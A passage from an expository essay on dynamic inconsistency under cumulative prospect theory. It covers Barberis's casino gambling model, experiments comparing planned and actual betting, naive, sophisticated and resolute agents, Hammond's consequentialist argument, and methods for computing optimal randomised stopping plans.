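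Among traders, 46% used loss-exit plans most often, 32% used gain-exit plans most often, and 22% most often set equal distances, the brokerage's default. Of individual positions, 39% had loss-exit plans, 34% had gain-exit plans and 26% had equal distances. Traders' plans lean in the direction Barberis predicted, but many do not fit the prediction.

After opening a position, traders most often moved the loss limit further away if the position was losing. If it was winning, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. With borrowing taken into account, the median position opened with its gain limit 3.94 percentage points further away than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points further away than the gain limit. Simulated returns based on the opening limits have a positive skew of 0.3, meaning a longer tail on the side of gains, but traders'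 actual returns had a skew of −3.29.

These records alone cannot establish dynamic inconsistency. Traders may have changed their minds about where prices were heading. They also knew from the start that they could move their limits, so they may never have planned to stick to them.

### A coin bet with up to 26 rounds

The experiments remove both problems by using a fair coin and, in one treatment, limits that participants could not change. They had 2,621 participants in total, including 295 in the main experiment, whom Heimer and colleagues randomly assigned to three treatments. Each round offered an even chance of doubling or losing 50 cents, and those who could play repeatedly received $13, enough for 26 rounds.

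| Treatment | Participants | What they could do | Took the first bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 97 | Play once | 61% |
| Sequential | 99 | Play up to 26 rounds, stopping at any time | 82% |
| Binding plan | 99 | Set a gain limit and a loss limit, then play until reaching one of them or round 26 | 95% |

As the model predicts, more people accepted the bet when it was the first in a series. Of those in the binding treatment, 85% chose a loss-exit plan, 7% a gain-exit plan and 8% equal limits. The average gain limit was $7.88 and the average loss limit was $4.06.

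Behavior in the sequential treatment differed from these plans. The first toss gives the cleanest comparison because chance alone determines who wins it. Under the binding plans, a participant who won the first toss was 12 percentage points more likely to continue beyond round 3 than one who lost it. In the sequential treatment, a participant who won it was 27 points less likely to continue. The gap between the treatments narrows in later rounds, as the first toss becomes a weaker guide to a participant's total. When the binding plans were simulated, 49% of outcomes were losses and 40% were gains. The sequential participants finished with a loss in 36% of cases and a gain in 48%, but their losses tended to be larger.

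The treatments involved different people, so the experiment compares one group's plans with another group's actions. The people who declined to play without binding limits could have biased this comparison. Heimer and colleagues therefore assumed that all of them would have chosen loss-exit plans, and randomly removed the same number of such plans from the binding group. The two distributions of outcomes still differed significantly.

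CPT fits the differences between treatments better than it fits the level of risk-taking. No loss-averse CPT agent who weights probabilities the same way for gains and losses would accept a single fair bet, yet 61% of participants did. This seems to be partly because they were betting money they had just been given. When Heimer and colleagues instead offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, without an initial endowment, acceptance fell to 39%, 67% and 79% in the three treatments, but the differences between treatments remained.

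They also tested whether people wrongly believed that a stopping rule could make betting on a fair coin profitable on average. About 95% of participants entered whether or not they were told that the average result of any plan was zero.

Another experiment tested whether skewness, rather than the chance to play repeatedly, attracts people. It gave 148 participants a choice between a sure $3, a lottery paying $6 with probability 0.4 and $1 otherwise, and a lottery paying $5 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Both lotteries average $3 and have the same variance, but the first is positively skewed, like a loss-exit plan, and the second is negatively skewed. About 76% chose a lottery, and 77% of those chose the positively skewed one. CPT at the median estimates also ranks that lottery above the other, but it ranks the sure $3 above both, whether the reference point is 0 or $3, so it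 does not predict that most participants would gamble.

### Do people foresee the reversal?

In Barberis's model, the option to commit changes whether sophisticated agents enter but not whether naive ones do. The higher entry rate with binding limits (95%, versus 82% without them) therefore suggests that some participants expected to deviate from their plans.

A further treatment shows that this foresight is incomplete. Participants set limits without knowing whether they would be binding, then found out before deciding whether to play. The 149 people with non-binding limits could continue after reaching one. Of these, 93% chose to play, about the same as the 94% with binding limits and more than the 85% in the same study who set no limits. Yet 81% of the participants who reached a non-binding limit kept playing. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". It resembles a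 form of naivety described by Barberis, in which people know they will be tempted to abandon their plan but wrongly expect to resist.

This matters because most limits outside the laboratory are non-binding. European rules, for example, require investment firms to notify clients when a portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the quarter. Heimer and colleagues warn that such notices could encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid, because they wrongly believe they will stop when the notice arrives.

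### Rival explanations

Heimer and colleagues compared the results with the predictions of several other models:

- Expected utility with a concave utility function predicts that people will refuse fair bets, whether single or in a series, and that they will never depart from a plan.
- Rank-dependent utility, which lacks a reference point, can produce loss-exit plans. However, it predicts that people will depart from them in much the same way after gains and losses, usually by playing on.
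- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards, predicts that people will not start at all.
- A reference point that unexpectedly moves after each round predicts that people will stop earlier than planned, but equally so after gains and losses.
- Myopic loss aversion, under which people accept a series of bets because a loss overall is less likely than a loss on one bet, works only for bets with a positive average return.

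Of these models, only CPT with a fixed reference point predicts loss-exit plans, gain-exit behaviour and a demand for commitment together. Probability weighting produces the reversal, and the curved value function helps explain its direction, since it makes people cautious when ahead and willing to gamble when behind.

The comparison covers only average patterns and does not include every candidate theory. Salience theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that stand out, also predicts loss-exit plans. Heimer and colleagues mention an experiment from around the same time, based on that theory, in which participants again took more risk after losses than they had planned.

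### Was the plan or the reversal the mistake?

When people plan one thing and do another, either the plan or the action could be the mistake. CPT can't identify which, because probability weighting and the reference point affect both. Heimer and colleagues looked for evidence in a separate study of 160 people, who played the first round and saw the result before stating the most they were willing to win or lose in total, including that round. The researchers used this design to focus participants on final outcomes rather than the latest win or loss.

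In this study, people set gain limits that were, on average, two to three times their loss limits or more, whether they had just lost or just won. Final outcomes were positively skewed, as they were under the binding plans. Heimer and colleagues conclude that the initial plan better reflects what people want, and that the reversal leaves them worse off.

The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive at best. The limits that participants set after the first round took effect automatically, so these participants had both a means of commitment and a new way of looking at the choice. Participants in the sequential treatment had neither. An agent that was still dynamically inconsistent might also set a tight loss limit if the limit were binding.

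Heimer and colleagues used CPT simulations to estimate the costs, taking the initial plan as the standard. Depending on the parameters, a sophisticated agent would pay up to 83 cents, or 1.66 times the stake for one round, for the ability to commit. The total loss to a naive agent, which enters and then departs from its plan, reaches about twice the stake. The reliability of these figures depends on the model and on the choice of standard.

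### Other experiments on planned and actual gambling

Earlier studies mostly used two rounds. Barberis cites experiments by Barkan and Busemeyer (1999) and by Andrade and Iyer (2009) in which people gambled more than planned after an early loss. Only Barkan and Busemeyer found that people also gambled less than planned after an early gain. *Study: Gamblers Who Lose Bet More*, published by Live Science, gives figures for what appears to be Andrade and Iyer's work. Of the students who lost the first game, 40% departed from their plan, and nine in ten of those bet more than planned. The winners kept to their plans. This asymmetry fits Barberis's finding that the inconsistency is more severe on the losing side.

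Findings about what people plan are less consistent than findings about what they do. According to Heimer and colleagues, two earlier studies found that people plan to bet more after a gain than after a loss, while a 2003 study by Barkan and Busemeyer found the opposite. In all three, people took more risk after a loss when they came to choose. More recently, *Gambling for redemption* reported three experiments in which people were more likely to gamble after an unfortunate event than after a fortunate one, even though the event was irrelevant to the choice.

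Some studies have instead found that people become more cautious after losing. Imas (2016) explains this in a way that supports the fixed reference point in the casino model, but only within a single visit. Before people settle a loss, they judge the next bet together with it and take more risk to win the money back. After they settle it, their reference point moves and they take less risk. Heimer and colleagues therefore paid participants only after the last bet.

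In the doctoral thesis *Navigating Risk*, Nabil (2024) tested whether the casino model explains individual behavior. Participants earned money in a task, played the casino game with and without commitment, and made a separate set of choices from which Nabil estimated their risk preferences. Nabil then sorted them into the types in the existing theory. Participants departed from their plans, but the existing types explained the decisions of only a small proportion of participants, and Nabil proposes an additional "quasi-naive" type. This result is compatible with the average pattern that Heimer and colleagues found, because their main experiment observed each person either planning or playing and so could not show whether the same individual planned like a naive CPT agent and then played like one.

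The way researchers elicit plans may also matter. A pair of limits cannot express a plan that changes over time, such as leaving with a small gain late in the evening but not early on. *Eliciting Stopping Times* (Ebert and Voigt, 2023) proposes an experimental method for recording a person's complete plan, including how it depends on the time and the results so far. In Barberis's model, the best plan can depend on both.

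## Should a CPT agent commit, replan or anticipate its replanning?

Suppose the agent in the two-stage example can take a sure 6.2 instead of playing. With the same preferences as before (linear value, a reference point of 0 and δ = 0.65), the game is worth 6.63 if the agent takes the 4 after tails and 5.99 if it tosses again. The precommitted agent enters and keeps to its plan of taking the 4. The naive agent enters with the same plan but tosses again after tails, so it ends up with a gamble worth 5.99, less than the 6.2 it turned down. The sophisticated agent foresees the second toss and takes the 6.2. The three agents would make these same choices for any sure amount between 5.99 and 6.63.

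| Policy | What the agent does | CPT value at the start | Value once tails has come up | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Enters, takes the 4 on tails | 6.63 | 4.00 | 7.0 |
| Naive | Enters, tosses again on tails | 5.99 | 4.39 | 7.5 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 6.2 | 6.20 | 6.20 | 6.2 |

Each policy is best in one of the last three columns. Commitment is best by the agent's preferences at the start. The naive policy has the highest expected return, because a second toss pays 5 on average. After tails, an agent looking back would rather have stayed out, as the policy that anticipates replanning does. Anyone who recommends one of these policies must therefore also defend a standard for judging it.

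### Why a naive agent may never stop

With more opportunities to replan, the loss can be far more than a few tenths. In *Until the Bitter End* (2015), Ebert and Strack studied a naive CPT agent that can stop at any moment and has no deadline. Its wealth follows a diffusion, a random path without jumps that economists often use to model share prices. The agent continues whenever some plan scores higher than stopping now, regardless of what it planned earlier. Ebert and Strack proved that under two assumptions this agent never stops.

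One assumption is that the value function has finite slopes on both sides of every wealth level, and that the slope just below is at most λ times the slope just above, for some finite λ. If the only kink is at the reference point, this λ is the agent's loss aversion. The other assumption is that some probability p satisfies both

w₊(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp) and w₋(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp).

Here w₊ and w₋ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. The inequalities mean that the agent overweights an unlikely gain, and underweights the likely loss that goes with it, by enough to overcome loss aversion. The usual weighting functions, including Tversky and Kahneman's, satisfy these inequalities. The power value function x^a violates the assumption about slopes because it is infinitely steep at the reference point, but Ebert and Strack treated that case separately and got similar results.

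These assumptions imply that at every wealth level the agent likes some small, fair bet with an unlikely large gain and a likely small loss. For example, suppose the agent has a linear value function with λ = 2.25 and δ = 0.65, and a bet wins 19 with probability 0.05 and loses 1 otherwise. The gain gets a weight of 0.122 and the loss 0.824, so the bet is worth 19 × 0.122 − 2.25 × 0.824 = 0.46 to the agent. The agent would still accept if the prize were only 16, although it would then lose 0.15 on average. According to Ebert and Strack, the probability of winning in such a bet can be as high as 7.2% with Tversky and Kahneman's weighting and λ = 2.25.

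An agent watching a random path can construct such a bet for itself. If its wealth is 100 and the path is fair, a plan to stop at either 99 or 119 gives it a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 119 first. If wealth falls to 99, the agent would rather continue with a plan to stop at 98 or 118 than stop there. If wealth rises to 119, it would rather continue with a plan to stop at 118 or 138. Each time the agent reaches a planned stopping point, it makes a new plan and continues.

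This holds even when the odds are unfavourable. If the thresholds are close enough together, the path's downward drift hardly affects which one it reaches first, and the agent likes skewed bets of any size, however small. The agent therefore keeps gambling in a casino with unfavourable odds until it is bankrupt, which happens with probability 1. It also never exercises an option that it could exercise at a profit today. By contrast, Ebert and Strack showed that even a strongly risk-loving expected-utility maximiser stops if the odds are bad enough and the path is not too variable.

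In the two-stage example, the naive agent at least gets what it prefers after tails. That defence fails in the casino, because at every moment the agent would rather stop than go bankrupt for certain. It keeps gambling only because it wrongly expects to stop soon.

The theorem's practical relevance depends on how strong the probability weighting is. At δ = 0.65, it needs only familiar kinds of bets. At δ = 0.99, where the weighting is barely noticeable, the assumption still holds, but with λ = 2.25 the gain must have a probability below about 10⁻³⁵. No experiment has measured how people weight such small probabilities. Ebert and Strack themselves regard never stopping as an unrealistic prediction and acknowledge that CPT may give strange results at very small probabilities even for a single choice.

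### Why a sophisticated agent may never start

A sophisticated agent, by contrast, foresees its own reversals but cannot commit. Strack and Ebert found in *Never, Ever Getting Started* that, for most CPT specifications, such an agent never gambles or invests, however high the expected gains. It takes fewer risks than an expected-utility maximiser with the same value function.

*General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou, 2019) explains that a plan with a near lower threshold and a distant upper one looks attractive at the start, but not from just below the upper threshold. Under the earlier plan to stop at 99 or 119, with the reference point fixed at 100, an agent whose wealth reaches 118 can stop with a gain of 18, or continue for a 95% chance of a gain of 19 and a 5% chance of a loss of 1. Continuing is worth 19 × 0.824 − 2.25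 × 0.122, or about 15.4, so the agent stops.

The actual upper threshold is therefore 118. But then the agent has the same problem at 117. If it can stop only at whole numbers, the problem recurs at each lower number down to 100, where the plan is reduced to an even chance of gaining or losing 1. A loss-averse agent refuses this bet, so it never starts. In continuous time, the agent can consider points so close to the upper threshold that even a strong upward drift makes little difference.

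Huang and colleagues say the result applies to plans with two thresholds and to agents that strongly overweight small probabilities of large losses. At the start, the agent would like to play if it could commit to a plan. Because it can't, it gives up an expected gain that may be very large.

### Private coins, deadlines and equilibrium

Both extremes depend on what the agent can do and on which bets are available. Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017), in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context*, showed that a naive agent in Ebert and Strack's model may quit voluntarily if it can randomise.

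The bet with a 5% chance of winning 19 shows why randomising can appeal to a CPT agent. Taking the bet is worth 0.46 and refusing it is worth 0. If the agent flips a private coin to decide whether to take it, the probability of winning falls to 0.025 and that of losing to 0.475. Their weights are 0.081 and 0.425, so the gamble is worth about 0.59, more than either taking or refusing the bet. An agent that adopts this plan quits at the first step half the time, and if it makes similar plans later, it will eventually stop.

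A deadline also limits replanning, but only if a single bet does not offer enough skewness to attract the agent. In Barberis's five-round casino, each bet is symmetric, so the agent needs several rounds to create a skewed gamble. Near the deadline, too few rounds remain to create one, and the agent may stop. Ebert and Strack replaced the fair bets with ones that win with probability 1/37, like a single number in French roulette. They found that an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates never stops, with or without a deadline, because one round already offers enough skewness. At these estimates, a stake of 1 on a number that pays 35 to 1 has a CPT value of about 0.16. The theorem does not readily apply to large, roughly even bets, such as $10,000 hands of blackjack.

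A deadline can also let a sophisticated agent start gambling. Hu and colleagues solved a ten-round casino model by working backwards from the last round and found that sophisticated gamblers may enter, usually with a plan to stop once they are ahead. They also proved that a sophisticated gambler never stops later than a naive one. If continuing is worthwhile given what the sophisticated gambler will do later, it is also worthwhile for a naive gambler, who believes it can follow any plan, including the sophisticated gambler's.

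Without a deadline, there is no last decision to start from. Huang and colleagues instead start with a rule that tells the agent whether to stop or continue at every wealth level, and revise it in steps that resemble Hu and Zhou's rounds of training. If a step leaves the rule unchanged, the rule is an equilibrium, because no self gains by departing from it. Huang and colleagues proved that, for one-dimensional diffusions under mild conditions, every equilibrium is the limit of repeated steps from some initial rule. One possible initial rule is the naive one, which a single step can turn into an equilibrium.

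In an example from lecture slides by Huang (2023), the naive agent always plans to stop when its wealth has grown by a fixed factor from its current level. If the factor is 2, an agent with 100 plans to stop at 200, but when it has 150 it plans to stop at 300, so it never stops. This agent underweights unlikely events, unlike a typical CPT agent, so overweighted jackpots are not the only cause of endless postponement. Its expected wealth grows, but on almost every path its wealth eventually shrinks towards zero. An agent that expects all its later selves to continue forever should therefore stop at once, whatever its wealth.

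"Always stop" is a rather weak equilibrium. If every later self would stop immediately, continuing for an instant changes nothing, so no self has a reason to depart from the rule. A problem may also have many equilibria, and a sophisticated agent must then decide which to expect. For other parameters, Huang and colleagues found that both naive and sophisticated agents start and later stop at an ordinary threshold, so their model does not always lead to an extreme.

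### Hammond's argument for independence

One response is that a rational agent should not have CPT preferences. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued for this with an example retold in Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and you draw a ball at 9:00. Orange wins a prize Q, while white lets you choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa thought that your choice after a white ball should not depend on Q, and that the choice you announce at 8:55 should match the one you make at 9:05. Agreeing with him amounts to accepting the independence axiom. A CPT agent may violate both conditions, as the two-stage agent does when the payment for heads takes the place of Q.

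Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned this intuition into a theorem about decision trees, diagrams that branch at each choice and each chance event. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published an AI-written summary of the theorem that Hammond called very good. It lists three main premises:

- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, the agent's behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, whatever their shape.
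- Consistency: at any point in a tree, the agent must choose as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the agent's rule for choosing must cover every finite tree.

Together these imply complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. With continuity added, the agent must maximise expected utility.

The two-stage example shows how the premises conflict with CPT. If the agent chose its whole plan before the first toss, it would plan to take the 4 after tails, so consequentialism requires it to do the same when it chooses in stages. But if it only had to choose between a sure 4 and one toss, it would toss, so consistency requires it to toss after tails. The precommitted agent violates consistency, while the naive and sophisticated agents violate consequentialism because what they get depends on when they choose.

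The theorem therefore counts against CPT only if a rational agent must accept both premises. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that no single account of the agent's aims supports both. If the aim at each moment is to get the best of the gambles still open, there is nothing wrong with tossing after tails, because the gamble the agent preferred at the start is no longer available. If the aim is to bring about the best of the gambles that were open at the start, there is nothing wrong with taking the 4. Having both aims would call for a compromise between them, not a change of preferences.

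I find this reply convincing when the theorem is used as an argument about how well an agent does by its own standards, though it does not remove the intuition behind Raiffa's questions. Etchart (2002) similarly argues that the usual arguments from dynamic inconsistency to independence rely on assumptions that an agent may reasonably reject. Hill (2020) argues that the standard formulation of dynamic consistency is mistaken, but mainly for choices where the probabilities are unknown.

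### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the second premise, consistency. He called it "consequentialism", a name Hammond uses for a different premise. Machina argued that an agent whose preferences violate independence has no reason to treat the rest of the tree as a fresh problem. In his view, a risk that the agent ran but that did not come to pass has been "consumed" and is still relevant to the agent's later choices.

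The agent therefore keeps the whole original gamble in its calculation. After tails, it still counts the 10 it could have won on heads, with its original probability. It compares 6.63 with 5.99, rather than 4 with 4.39, and takes the 4 as planned. A Machina agent behaves exactly like a precommitted one, but needs nothing to bind it because it never comes to prefer the toss.

If the agent sticks to its original plan, its choice depends on outcomes that can no longer happen. After tails, it takes the 4 if heads would have paid 10, but tosses again if heads would have paid nothing. It must therefore remember what it could have won and know where the decision tree began. The tree might start at the first toss, or it might include a risk the agent ran that morning or ten years ago, and the theory gives a definite answer only once someone specifies the tree. Ordinary replanning avoids this problem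 because it considers only the options ahead, but it lets the agent reverse its original plan.

### Keeping a resolution

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different way to keep to a plan in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out because it resolved to, even if it would now prefer something else. Lotito treats this as substantially equivalent to Machina's proposal, and the two agents act alike. But their preferences after tails can differ, because the resolute agent may still value the toss at 4.39 even though it takes the 4.

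An older example of Hammond's, which Lotito also describes, shows how the alternatives differ. Someone can take an addictive drug and stop while it is harmless, take it and become an addict, or abstain. At the start, they would most like to take it and stop, and least like to become an addict, but once addicted they prefer to continue. A naive person becomes an addict, a sophisticated person abstains, and a resolute person takes the drug and then stops.

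*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* distinguishes such temptations from the dynamic inconsistency of non-expected utility. The addict's preferences about outcomes have changed, so stopping means choosing an outcome they now like less. A CPT agent still ranks 10 above 4 and 4 above 0, so to keep its resolution it only has to act against its present ranking of gambles. If a rational agent has some freedom in how much risk to take in pursuit of its goals, this is easier to justify.

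According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen holds that the later self has an incentive to honour the resolution when resoluteness gives the best outcome for the earlier and later selves together. The offer of 6.2 is a hard case for this view. After tails, the agent gets 4 if it keeps its resolution and a toss worth 4.39 to it if it doesn't. It would have had 6.2 if it had never entered. The resolution benefited the self before the toss and the one that would have existed after heads. The self after tails has no selfish reason to comply, so a resolute agent must treat having made the resolution as a reason in itself to keep it.

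### Treating later selves as other players

A sophisticated agent doesn't assume that its later selves will follow its plan. Karni and Safra (1989) formalised this approach as behavioural consistency in *Ascending bid auctions with behaviorally consistent bidders*. They treated the decision maker at each point in a decision tree as a separate player in a game and looked for an equilibrium. The agent keeps its preferences even if they violate independence.

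*Behaviorally consistent optimal stopping rules* (Karni and Safra, 1990) applies the idea to a search with a limited number of stages, in which the searcher cannot go back to an earlier offer. If the searcher never prefers a mixture of gambles to the better of its components, they accept any offer above a reservation level. If they never consider a mixture worse than the worse of its components, the best behaviour involves randomising. *Unbounded Behaviorally Consistent Stopping Rules* (Karni and Safra, 1994) extends the first result to searches without a limit. Under expected utility, the reservation level would rise with the number of stages allowed, but here it need not.

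CPT does not generally meet the condition for a reservation level. With the private coin, for example, a mixture was worth 0.59, more than either of its components, which were worth 0.46 and 0. Karni and Safra's approach still applies to a CPT agent, but it does not guarantee their simple stopping rule.

An agent that anticipates its replanning can compute its policy backwards if it has finitely many decisions. At each last decision, it picks the action with the highest CPT value. It then holds those choices fixed, works out the distribution of total return that each earlier action would produce, and picks again. To do this, it must track the accumulated return and pass back whole distributions rather than single values. The agent will have no reason to change the resulting plan later, but it is not the plan with the highest CPT value at the start.

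Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, developed learning algorithms that find policies of this kind. Their formula covers objectives that combine expected rewards with a nonlinear function of an expected final state, such as a trade-off between mean and variance. They mention prospect theory as a motivation, but the formula does not cover CPT's weighting of the whole distribution.

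Lesmana and Pun also argue that an agent should often prefer such a policy to a precommitted one. The environment may differ from what the agent expected, especially over a long period, and a learning agent that acts for people should stay open to revising its plans. But this is a reason to update beliefs, not to give up the original objective. An agent that discovers the coin is biased can revise its probabilities and still choose the plan that would have been best from the start, given what it now knows. Their other argument, that precommitted policies are hard to find without a Bellman recursion, is stronger for CPT.

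### What each policy costs

The naive policy is the hardest to defend because the agent's mistake is partly factual. It enters the game for 6.63, falsely assuming that it will take the 4. One can criticise this without deciding whether the earlier or later preferences should count. The higher expected return in the table doesn't justify the policy, since this agent isn't trying to maximise expected return, and the same policy leads to ruin in a casino with bad odds.

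A trader can also exploit a naive agent. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that commits it to tossing again after tails. It pays a fee of 0.1 to exchange this for a ticket that pays 4 on tails. If tails comes up, it pays another 0.1 to change back, which leaves it with its original gamble less 0.2. If heads comes up, it gets the same 10 as before, less 0.1. Either way, it has less than if it had not traded. A sophisticated agent that foresaw the offer to change back would refuse the first exchange, and a resolute one would refuse the second.

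The sophisticated agent also loses something. By its preferences at the start, it gives up 0.43 when it takes the 6.2, because it cannot count on itself to take the 4. It would pay up to this amount to be bound to taking the 4. If it pays 0.3, it gets 9.7 on heads and 3.7 on tails. But it could have entered without binding itself, taken the 4 and got 10 or 4, which is 0.3 more in either case. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* considers this the best argument that something is wrong with such an agent, since it does worse by its preferences over outcomes alone.

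The agent may also pay to avoid free information. If the sure 6.2 is not available, the agent values the game at 6.63 when it must choose before seeing the first toss and at 5.99 when it can choose afterwards, so it would pay up to 0.64 to be made to choose first. An expected-utility maximiser would never do this, because it could always see the result and still make the same choice.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has replied that the cheaper course was never available, because an agent that knows it will toss after tails cannot simply decide at the start to take the 4 for free. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* objects that the option is unavailable only because the agent insists on following its current preferences among gambles, which itself needs a defence. If only outcomes matter in themselves, the agent may go against those preferences by taking the 4 after tails, or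 by refusing to pay for binding and accepting that it will toss. Either choice avoids the sure loss without making the agent an expected-utility maximiser.

The paper also considers an agent that cares about gambles in themselves, for example one that values certainty for its own sake. Such an agent might even prefer a sure outcome to a gamble whose every outcome is better. It would then be hard to say that paying 0.3 to be bound is a mistake, but equally hard to justify any general rule for choosing among gambles.

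The best choice therefore depends on whether the agent can keep a resolution without being forced to. McClennen concedes that if it can't, he can no longer charge that sophisticated choice does worse in practice, because only feasible plans are relevant. Experiments by Heimer and colleagues suggest that some people doubt they can keep their resolutions. If the agent can keep to its plan unaided, doing so is best by its initial preferences. If it can't, it should buy a binding commitment when the price is less than the difference in CPT value, and otherwise choose the best plan it will follow.

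## How can a committed CPT policy be computed?

An agent that can commit to a plan must still find the best one. Barberis did this by evaluating every plan that depends only on the round and the current winnings, but a casino with T rounds has 2^(T(T+1)/2) of them. When Hu and colleagues ran this search on a desktop computer, five rounds took 39 seconds and seven took 27 hours. They estimated that eight would take 300 days.

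Their alternative is a change of variable, from plans to probability distributions of the final winnings. This works because the CPT value of a plan depends only on that distribution. The method has three steps: describe the distributions that some plan can produce, maximise the CPT value over them, and construct a plan that produces the best one. Hu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2012 paper by Xu and Zhou on stopping in continuous time.

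### The three steps in a two-round casino

Suppose the casino offers at most two fair bets of 1, and the agent has a = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.25. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that it leaves with a gain of at least 1 and of at least 2, and let y₁ and y₂ be the same probabilities for losses. The CPT value is then

w(x₁) + 0.87w(x₂) − 1.25[w(y₁) + 0.87w(y₂)],

where 0.87 is 2^0.9 − 1, the value of the second unit won.

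The first step is to find the constraints on these four numbers. Average winnings must be zero because the bets are fair, so x₁ + x₂ = y₁ + y₂. After two rounds, the average distance of the winnings from zero can be at most 1, so x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed 1/2. For example, an even chance of winning or losing 2 has an average of zero but takes more than two rounds to produce. Hu and colleagues proved that the agent can reach any distribution that satisfies these conditions if it can toss private coins.

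The second step is to maximise the CPT value. The maximum is 0.0657, at roughly x₁ = 0.195, x₂ = 0.155, y₁ = 0.35 and y₂ = 0.

The third step recovers the plan. The agent must finish 1 behind with probability 0.35. It has a one-half chance of losing the first bet, so it should enter with probability 0.70 and leave if it loses. It then wins the first bet with probability 0.35, and it must finish exactly 1 ahead with probability 0.195 − 0.155 = 0.04. So after a win it leaves with probability 0.04/0.35, or about 11%, and otherwise plays the second round.

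Without coins, the best plan is to enter and play again only after a win. It is worth 0.0581, so the coins add 13%. With a = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1, they add 94%.

### Longer games with a deadline

The Skorokhod embedding problem is to find a stopping rule that gives a random process a chosen final distribution. Hu and colleagues solve it for a deadline of T rounds by tracking the average distance between the agent's winnings and each whole number k. Before the first bet, this distance is |k|. Each round of play replaces the distance at k with the average of the distances at k − 1 and k + 1, but the agent must keep it from exceeding the distance at k in the target distribution. The agent can achieve the target distribution if every distance can reach its target value within T rounds.

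The calculation also gives the plan. Each level of winnings has a critical round. An agent at that level continues before the critical round, stops after it, and may toss a coin to decide in that round. The number of variables and constraints grows only in proportion to T, which makes much longer games solvable.

| Rounds | Scoring every plan | Optimising over distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 seconds | 205 seconds |
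| 6 | 771 seconds | 220 seconds |
| 7 | 27 hours | 280 seconds |
| 8 | About 300 days (estimate) | 350 seconds |
| 50 | Not feasible | 7.2 hours |

The CPT value is not a concave function of the distribution, so a standard solver may stop at a local optimum. In the five-round game with a = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the solver's plan is almost the same as the one Barberis found by exhaustive search. Under the solver's plan, the agent leaves with probability 0.009 after four wins and 0.037 when 2 ahead after four rounds, where Barberis's agent always continues. The CPT value rises only from 0.33694 to 0.33696.

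With ten rounds and λ = 1.5, the best plan is loss-exit when a = 0.95 and δ = 0.5, and gain-exit when a = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. When both are 0.95, the agent does not enter the casino. The published version, *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, reports that Barberis's main conclusions hold for much longer games, and that naive agents commonly keep gambling whenever they are losing.

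Private coins also affect whether an agent enters the casino. Barberis's formula showed that 26 rounds are enough to attract an agent with a = 0.88, δ = 0.65 and λ = 2.25. Hu and colleagues found that 25 are enough if the agent can toss coins. They also proved that an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's separate estimates of δ, 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, will enter even a one-round casino.

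However, a single even bet appeals to this agent only if the probability of playing is below about 1 in 13,000, because only then does the stronger weighting of gains outweigh loss aversion. The best plan plays about once in 60,000 visits and has a CPT value of about 0.0001 of the stake, so in practice the agent doesn't bet.

### Why a coin can replace memory

Barberis's plans depend only on the round and the current winnings, and involve no coin tosses. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* (2016) showed that an agent can do strictly better by also considering the order of its wins and losses. That order is useful only as a substitute for a coin toss, so the plans that Hu and colleagues compute, which do involve coin tosses, can ignore it and still be optimal among all plans.

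Suppose an agent is 1 ahead after three rounds. It may have lost the first, second or third bet, and these three histories are equally likely if it never stops earlier. If it plans to leave only when the loss came last, it leaves in one case out of three. Leaving at random with probability 1/3 gives the same final distribution, because the next bets do not depend on how the agent got there. The same replacement works for any plan that uses history.

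The reverse is not true, because a biased coin can produce any probability, while choosing actions by history can produce only certain ones. Three equally likely histories can produce a probability of 1/3 or 2/3 but not 0.11, and after a single win there is only one history. Randomizing can also benefit a CPT agent, who may prefer a mixture of two gambles to either gamble alone.

In *Casino gambling problem under probability weighting*, Hu (2016) compared the three kinds of plan in a six-round game with a = 0.9, δ = 0.4 and λ = 2.25. Hu and colleagues later found a better randomised plan for the same game.

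| Plan | CPT value |
|---|---|
| Best plan based on the round and current winnings, without coins | 0.250440 |
| Best plan that also uses the order of results, without coins | 0.250693 |
| Randomised plan found by trial and error | 0.250702 |
| Best randomised plan based on the round and current winnings | 0.257483 |

Using the order of results adds only 0.1%, while the best coins add 2.8%.

### Casinos that never close

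Without a deadline, the first step is much simpler. He, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling*, allow private coins but exclude doubling strategies, in which gamblers keep raising their exposure until they win. The gambler can then reach any distribution over the integers with an average of zero. The second step becomes the difficult one, because there may be no best distribution.

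A plan to leave when 1 behind or N ahead reaches N with probability 1/(N + 1). At Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the plan is worth about 4.1 if N is 1,000 and about 39 if N is 1,000,000. It keeps improving as N grows because the value of the prize rises as N^0.88, while its decision weight falls only as N^−0.61. More generally, He and colleagues show that this happens whenever the value exponent for gains, a (here 0.88), exceeds the probability-weighting parameter for gains, δ (here 0.61). In the limit, the agent's plan is therefore loss-exit, meaning that it stops at a fixed loss and never stops while winning.

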